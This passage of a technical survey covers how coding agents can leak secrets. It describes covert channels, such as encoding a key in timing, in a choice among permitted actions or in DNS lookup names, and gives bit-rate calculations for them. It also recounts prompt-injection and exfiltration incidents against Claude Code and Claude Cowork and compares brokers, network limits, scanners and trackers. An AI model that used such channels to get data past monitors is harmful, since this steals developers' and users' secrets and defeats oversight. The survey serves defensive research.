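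Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in their language, including agents that generate and run code. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. That leak may be only one bit per run, but they warn that an untracked retry loop can rerun the program and leak another bit each time. Harnesses often retry failed steps, so a tracker for agents should treat retries as part of the run.

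### Timing, size and shared resources

A program can also convey information through how it performs a permitted action. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists four ways: the time between requests, the length of a legitimate output, whether a request happens, and the choice among acceptable wordings or orders. The last two are also implicit flows, so the classes overlap. Lampson's example of data encoded in the size of a bill belongs with these four, as do label changes that another process can observe.

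Processes on one machine also share its processor, memory caches and disk. If a process with the label {env} uses the processor heavily, an unlabelled process may run more slowly and could measure the difference. Because no message passes between them, the second process stays unlabelled. Removing such a channel requires giving each process separate hardware or a fixed share of the resource, regardless of need. Neither ActPlane nor FIDES covers side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

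*AgenticOS* aims to narrow these channels, not eliminate them. It would send external requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to fixed sizes and restrict sensitive outputs to templates. Suppose each window lasts one minute and an observer can tell only whether a request was sent in it. Each window then reveals at most one bit, so a 128-bit key could still leak in a little over two hours.

### How many choices it takes to leak a key

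This calculation works for any channel in which an observer watches an agent choose among permitted actions. If there are n distinguishable actions, one choice carries at most log₂(n) bits. Doing nothing counts as an action if the observer can recognise it. A sequence of k choices has nᵏ possible outcomes, and conveying any possible 128-bit key exactly requires at least 2¹²⁸ of them:

nᵏ ≥ 2¹²⁸, so k ≥ 128 / log₂(n)

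If an agent chooses between two actions, each choice carries one bit, so leaking a 128-bit key takes at least 128 choices. If it chooses among sixteen actions, each choice carries four bits and 32 choices are enough. A gigabyte of source code contains 8 billion bits before compression, so leaking it through the same channels takes far longer.

| Data | Choices if n = 2 | Choices if n = 16 | Time if n = 16, at one choice a minute |
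|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| A gigabyte of source code | 8 billion | 2 billion | about 3,800 years |

Even if compression reduced the code to a tenth of its size, leaking it would take 380 years. A limit on the rate of visible actions therefore protects bulk data very well without slowing an agent much. To protect the key for a year, the monitor would have to permit fewer than 32 such choices in that year, but a coding agent can make that many in an hour. A rate limit can still protect a key that expires before the last bit arrives.

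Passwords that people choose are easier to leak. `hunter2` has seven characters, and if an attacker assumes only lowercase letters and digits, it contains at most about 36 bits, which an agent can leak by choosing among sixteen actions ten times. The attacker can also collect only part of the password and guess the rest.

The limit has to apply to the total over all sessions, or an agent can continue the next day where it stopped. This requires a record of past disclosures. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called GAAP that keeps such a record across tasks.

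### Quantitative information flow

Quantitative information flow is the theory of such limits. Instead of asking whether a program leaks, it measures how much an observer's uncertainty about a secret X falls after observing the output Y:

leakage = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A random 128-bit key has 128 bits of entropy before the observer sees anything. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses entropy to limit the information in an agent's messages. A message that can take one of |D| permitted values, or one further outcome, carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits.

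Further processing of an output cannot add information about the secret. Eisenach and colleagues use this principle to limit leaks from both ends. For each kind of protected data, the harness would count the bytes that enter the agent and the bytes the agent sends afterwards:

leak ≤ min(bytes in, bytes out)

An agent that has read 64 protected bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 protected bytes. Similarly, an agent that has read two kilobytes of a large codebase can't leak the rest. This limit gives little protection to a key, because a 128-bit key is only 16 bytes long and the agent has read all of them.

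Eisenach and colleagues also propose separating a private agent, which holds the secrets, from a public agent, which has network access. The public agent sends a menu of N options, and the private agent answers with the number of one option, which conveys at most log₂(N) bits however much the private agent has read. The public agent has to understand the menu without help, since any text derived from secrets counts in full. With a menu of 256 options, each answer carries one byte, so 16 answers could convey the key. They have not implemented this part of their design.

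Average leakage can also be misleading, as Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009. Suppose one program publishes a random 128-bit key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise publishes nothing. It leaks about 16 bits on average. Another program always publishes the first 17 bits of the key. The first program has the lower average, but it reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 111 bits to guess. Smith therefore preferred to measure an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Counting outcomes works for this measure too, because a program with n possible outcomes raises that chance by a factor of at most n.

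These limits are easier to calculate for a program than for a language model. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that an agent is too opaque and unpredictable for the usual analysis. Its monitor instead keeps a running total of how much information the agent's outputs could carry, so a secret counts even if its encoding is unknown.

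### Which missed flows matter for which agent

An agent that leaks secrets by mistake does so through the routes its normal work uses. It pushes files to repositories and sends requests to background services, so paths the tracker doesn't hook and flows that leave the machine matter most. The agent may reveal a little through an implicit flow, but it has no reason to encode a key in 32 separate decisions, and its developer can ignore covert channels.

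When an attacker steers the agent, which flows matter depends on what the attacker can observe. Attackers can read public comments and published files, so flows that leave the machine and the agent's visible choices matter. They normally cannot measure the load on the developer's processor, but code from a malicious software package could run on the same machine and measure it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such packages among the methods of outside attackers.

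An agent trying to leak a secret may use any of the four classes and can spread its choices over days, but it needs a recipient who can observe and correctly interpret those choices. Closing unhooked paths and off-machine flows forces the agent to use slower channels, which protects the source code much more than the shorter key.

### What researchers have measured

*Ghost in the Agent* has the most direct test of implicit flows in agents, with 40 cases in which planted text changes what the agent does without appearing in the resulting action. NeuroTaint replaces the planted text with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still have acted the same way. It detected 37 of the 40 cases, compared with 17 for FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the benchmark's 20 agent frameworks, so the gap may partly reflect how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks.

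The test covers how untrusted text influences an agent, rather than how an agent leaks secrets. NeuroTaint also analyzes records of finished runs, so it would detect a leaked key too late to prevent the leak. The same method could compare what an agent does when given the real password with what it does when given a random one, which would be a practical version of noninterference. But models vary from run to run, so a single difference would be weak evidence that the password affected the agent's actions.

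*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measured leakage from seven language models under attacks such as attempts to extract their hidden instructions. The number of queries an attacker needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information each answer revealed, as the theory predicts. Access to the model's reasoning or token probabilities added about half a bit of leakage per query. The models only answered questions, so the study did not test agents acting under a tracker.

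No published test appears to measure how much of a key a current coding agent can convey, or how accurately, through permitted actions while a tracker is running. Real agents may need more choices than the log₂(n) limit suggests, because it assumes a perfect sender and a perfect observer, but developers cannot safely rely on this when 32 choices could be enough.

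## Keeping the secret out of the agent's hands

If an agent can convey a key through 32 permitted choices, a better tracker cannot rule out a leak. A short argument explains why:

1. The agent holds the secret.
2. Outsiders can observe some of what the agent does.
3. No tracker covers every path from the secret to what they observe.

Some leakage therefore remains possible.

The argument is useful mainly because a developer can try to make any of its three premises false. It doesn't show that a leak is likely. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a similar choice for an agent that can read files and send email, between restricting the sensitive files and restricting the ways data can leave. Better tracking only weakens the third premise. For a password, the first premise is the easiest to make false, because the agent needs the database connection, not the password.

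### How a credential broker handles one request

A credential broker is a separate trusted program that uses a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. Jin, Guo and Cheung built one for web requests and remote commands (*CapSeal*, 2026). In one of their examples, an agent needs to send a request to a language-model service, and the broker keeps the key under the name `OPENAI_API_KEY`.

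1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the agent cannot claim to be another program.
2. The agent asks for permission to use the key. It gives the key's name, the host, the path, the method (here POST, which sends data) and the expected form of the request.
3. The broker checks its policy and then grants the permission, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it grants the permission, the agent gets a handle, which works only in this session.
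4. The agent sends the handle and the text of its request, with a sequence number and a timestamp that prevent anyone from replaying the message later.
5. The broker checks the host, path, size and form of the request, and rejects any login header that the agent supplied itself. It then attaches the real key, sends the request, removes credentials from the response and returns the rest.
6. The broker adds the event to a log that reveals later tampering.

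The model's context contains the key's name and the service's response, but never the key itself. Jin and colleagues chose not to build a general proxy because an agent could use one to redirect requests or change their contents.

In the tests with web requests, two systems that gave the agent the key revealed it in every trial when a prompt tried to extract it, and the broker never did. The broker's result was expected because the agent had no key to reveal, but it does show that the software did not return the key by accident. In the tests with remote commands, none of the three systems revealed the key, so those tests show no benefit from the broker. A second test, on using credentials for unauthorised requests, is uninformative because none of the systems allowed any. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

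### Placeholders and hidden operations

Many programs refuse to start if the variable that should hold a key is empty. Docker's *Credentials* describes sandboxes that avoid this by setting the variable to a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy outside the sandbox then writes the real key into requests to the right service. If a program checks the key's format, the developer can choose a placeholder that matches it, and the proxy replaces that placeholder wherever it appears in traffic to one named domain.

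In the running example, `.env` would hold the real port number and a placeholder for the password. The agent could print the file, find the wrong port and then search the web, because nothing it had read would need a label. This would avoid much of the over-tainting that began when the agent opened `.env`.

The database connection is harder. If logging in requires a value calculated from the password, the test program would calculate the wrong value from the placeholder, and the proxy would find no placeholder to replace. The broker itself would have to log in to the database and then relay the tests' queries.

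*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines placeholders with tracking in a modified version of Android. Before private data reaches the agent, the system replaces it with a typed reference such as `<payment-card:uuid>`, where `uuid` stands for a unique identifier. The agent can tell that it has a payment card but cannot read the number. To pay, it submits the reference to a trusted program, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the payment field. The same program can format, compare or combine hidden values, and it returns another reference if the result is still sensitive. The program would have to treat comparison results as sensitive too, or an agent could recover a value by repeated guessing, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

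The system also keeps a label on the hidden value as it is copied or transformed, and checks that label before displaying, storing or sending the data. It passed all five security tests, but Zhao and colleagues ran them on a payment app they had built for the purpose, with the sensitive fields already marked. In an app without such marks, the system has to use rules to detect sensitive fields, and the tests did not measure how many it would miss.

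In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) presents a reference design in which the agent holds no credentials, not even a stand-in. It is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent requests an operation, and a separate tool server that holds the credentials carries it out. For example, if the agent requests a restart of a failing payment service, a gateway checks the operation and its arguments, then holds the request because the service is in production. After an engineer approves that exact request, the tool server performs the restart, and Kubernetes checks the change against its own rules. The design is detailed, but the paper reports no measurements of attacks or overhead.

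### Tokens that expire

Some agents have to hold a credential because no broker supports the service they use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone who holds an ordinary API key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. A token that expires in minutes limits how long a thief can use it. NVIDIA recommends tokens with narrow permissions that the developer revokes as soon as the task ends.

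Expiry works well against slow leaks. In the earlier example, a 128-bit key took 32 minutes to leak. At that rate, a 15-minute token of the same length expires before half of it has leaked. Expiry helps much less if the agent posts the token in a public comment, because an attacker may use it within minutes.

People disagree about whether to give agents short-lived tokens or hide credentials from them completely. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, discusses a draft internet standard by Kenneth Hartman that recommends short-lived tokens as the main method. These tokens are bound to a cryptographic key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Posta prefers a proxy that never gives the agent a credential. He works on such a proxy, but his objection to relying on bound tokens is sound. The binding works only if the receiving service checks it, and he says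 that for many credentials, including GitHub's personal access tokens, no service does.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people, so that software cannot export them. This would prevent the keys from leaking, but an attacker who controls the agent could still use them through the hardware. The proposal therefore adds limits signed by a person and approval for individual actions.

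A short-lived token also offers less protection if the agent can read the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new short-lived tokens. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the consultancy KloudStax warns that such an agent effectively holds a long-lived secret.

### What a broker leaves exposed

A broker that serves any request lets the agent do anything the broker is authorized to do. Thakker calls such a proxy "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". *Caging the Agents* describes a 2026 healthcare design in which a proxy holds the agent's keys, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to the proxy but not the keys. The attacker cannot use the keys elsewhere, but can send requests through the proxy for as long as he controls the agent. In the running example, a broker that logs in any program on the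 machine would give `send.py` the same access to the database as the tests.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, rated various threats on a scale up to 25, with and without their company's broker. Their rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 with the broker, but their rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The researchers were judging their own product, though the small improvement they reported for the second threat makes their ratings more believable.

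A narrower broker can check what the agent does with its access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a Git proxy for the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. The sandbox holds a limited credential that only this proxy accepts. The proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch before it attaches the real GitHub token. The agent could still put private data in a file on that branch.

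Secrets can also come back in responses, for example in an error message that quotes the request. Jin and colleagues remove credentials from responses, but a filter that looks for the exact key would miss an encoded copy. Kenney and colleagues sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. However, their broker attaches the credential only to requests for one configured host, and none of the three was that host. The test shows that the broker did not send the credential to the wrong host, but it does not show whether the credential would stay hidden if the right host returned it. All 16 of their checks passed, but none involved a compromised destination.

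Docker's option to replace a placeholder anywhere in the traffic carries a similar risk. If the named domain also hosts a public forum and the proxy works as documented, an agent could post a comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would put the real secret in the public post. Writing the secret only into the login header avoids this where the service permits it.

Brokers have practical weaknesses too. In the tests by Kenney and colleagues, one connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, but the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, though a developer in a hurry might paste the key back into `.env`. A broker also collects many secrets in one place. Posta acknowledges that his design creates a database of every user's tokens, and Hartman's draft rates a compromise of the broker as critical. When the agent runs on a developer's own machine, the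 broker needs to run under an account or on a machine that the agent cannot control. Otherwise the agent can read the broker's files.

The largest gap is business data. A broker can hide a password because the agent needs only the access the password gives. But an agent that has to explain why a customer's invoice is wrong must read the invoice, so the broker has to return it, and the agent can then copy or summarise it. A broker for Roy's build would have the same problem with error messages.

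### Limiting where data can go

Network limits weaken the second premise by reducing what outsiders can observe. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance treats network limits as mandatory and hiding secrets from the agent only as recommended. This ranking makes sense for an agent that handles business data, since network limits protect that data as well as secrets.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* illustrates why such limits have to sit outside the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt included steps to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little basis for flagging them. A network that blocks unknown addresses would have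 stopped every attempt, whatever the encoding.

The strictest useful policy starts with no network access and adds only the destinations a task needs. Podala Narasimha's agent can reach only the gateway, one model provider and DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. Secrets can still leak through the model provider, which receives everything in the context, as he acknowledges. They can also leak through DNS, because his sample policy permits lookups of any name, which he doesn't discuss. An agent could encode a secret in a name such as `aHVudGVyMg.attacker.example` and look it up, and the request would normally reach a server that the attacker runs. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups for this reason.

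A list of permitted hosts also doesn't limit what the agent can do on those hosts. Anthropic learned this from an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which had to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers. An attacker planted a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the traffic because the host was approved. Anthropic now describes each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the host offers. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. Jin and colleagues' rule against login headers supplied by the agent would also block this attack.

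Any approved host that accepts uploads is therefore still a sink. A code host accepts comments, and a public package registry accepts new packages from anyone. A request to read a page can also carry data in its URL. Thakker recommends getting packages from a company's own mirror, which solves the registry problem, but he doubts that network rules can stop data from leaving in URLs. An allowed service may also be compromised. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, for example, agents escaped through a package proxy on their sandbox's list of allowed hosts, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026).

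Developers cannot block every way for data to leave the agent, because somebody has to see its work. But NVIDIA's testers found that network limits made their attacks slower and less reliable, even though they could still use the chat.

### Scanning what leaves

A scanner searches outgoing content for secrets, so it catches some leaks on paths that the tracker missed. One kind looks for text with the typical shape of a key. It can miss unfamiliar formats, as Kenney and colleagues note, and it also flags keys that no longer work. A more precise kind searches for the actual secrets, using a list that must be stored safely. Both kinds need access to the traffic before it is encrypted.

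Scanning and tracking produce nearly opposite errors. The table covers the case where the scanner has been given the password `hunter2` and the tracker has followed every copy from `.env`.

| Text about to leave | Scanner | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `hunter2`, copied from `.env` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `hunter2`, copied from an old backup with no label | Blocked | Allowed |
| `aHVudGVyMg==`, the encoded password | Allowed, unless the scanner also checks this encoding | Blocked |
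| "The password is an occupation and a digit" | Allowed | Blocked |
| "The port number is wrong", written after reading `.env` | Allowed | Blocked, a false alarm |
| A public tutorial with `hunter2` as its example password | Blocked, a false alarm | Allowed |

A scanner can check common encodings, but the agent can also reverse the password, encrypt it or split it between two messages. Thakker makes a similar point about filters meant to catch injected instructions, since an attacker needs only one variant that they miss. Scanning is still useful against careless agents, which mostly leak plain copies, and it is easy to add because it needs no record of where the data came from.

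Some companies sell tracking as "data lineage". In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* reported on a product that, according to its maker, records agents' prompts, tool calls and file reads and stops sensitive data before it leaves. The company also claims that its own AI models can follow data as other AI systems transform it. The article reports no independent test of these claims, so a buyer should ask how often the product misses an encoded or summarised copy.

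### The defences applied to the running example

The table applies each defence separately to the four steps of the running example. The broker itself logs in to the database, and the network rules allow connections only to the model provider, the database and GitHub.

| Step | Broker | Network limits | Scanner | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prints `.env` | The agent sees a placeholder | The password still reaches the model provider | Can remove the password from requests to the provider | The model context gets {env} |
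| The agent writes the report | The report contains no password | No effect | No effect until the report leaves | The report gets {env} |
| `send.py` contacts an outside host | The password is not there to send | Blocked | Blocks a plain copy | Blocked |
| The tests connect to the database | The broker logs in | Allowed | Needs an exception | Allowed by the rule for the database |

With a broker and network limits in place, tracking the password adds little protection in this example. Tracking is still useful when the tests print a customer's record. The broker has to return the record, the agent has to read it to find the fault, and GitHub is on the list of permitted hosts. If the agent then quotes the record in a public comment, the broker and the network rules allow it, and a scanner that checks only for passwords misses it. A label on everything the database returns would let the monitor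 stop the comment, or ask the developer first, while still letting the agent post comments before it has read any customer data.

Tracking also helps with secrets that nobody has registered. A broker protects only the credentials someone has moved into it, but developers leave passwords in shell histories and old configuration files. A rule can label a whole folder of such files without anyone knowing which ones contain a password. This is practical if the agent rarely needs to read those files for its ordinary work.
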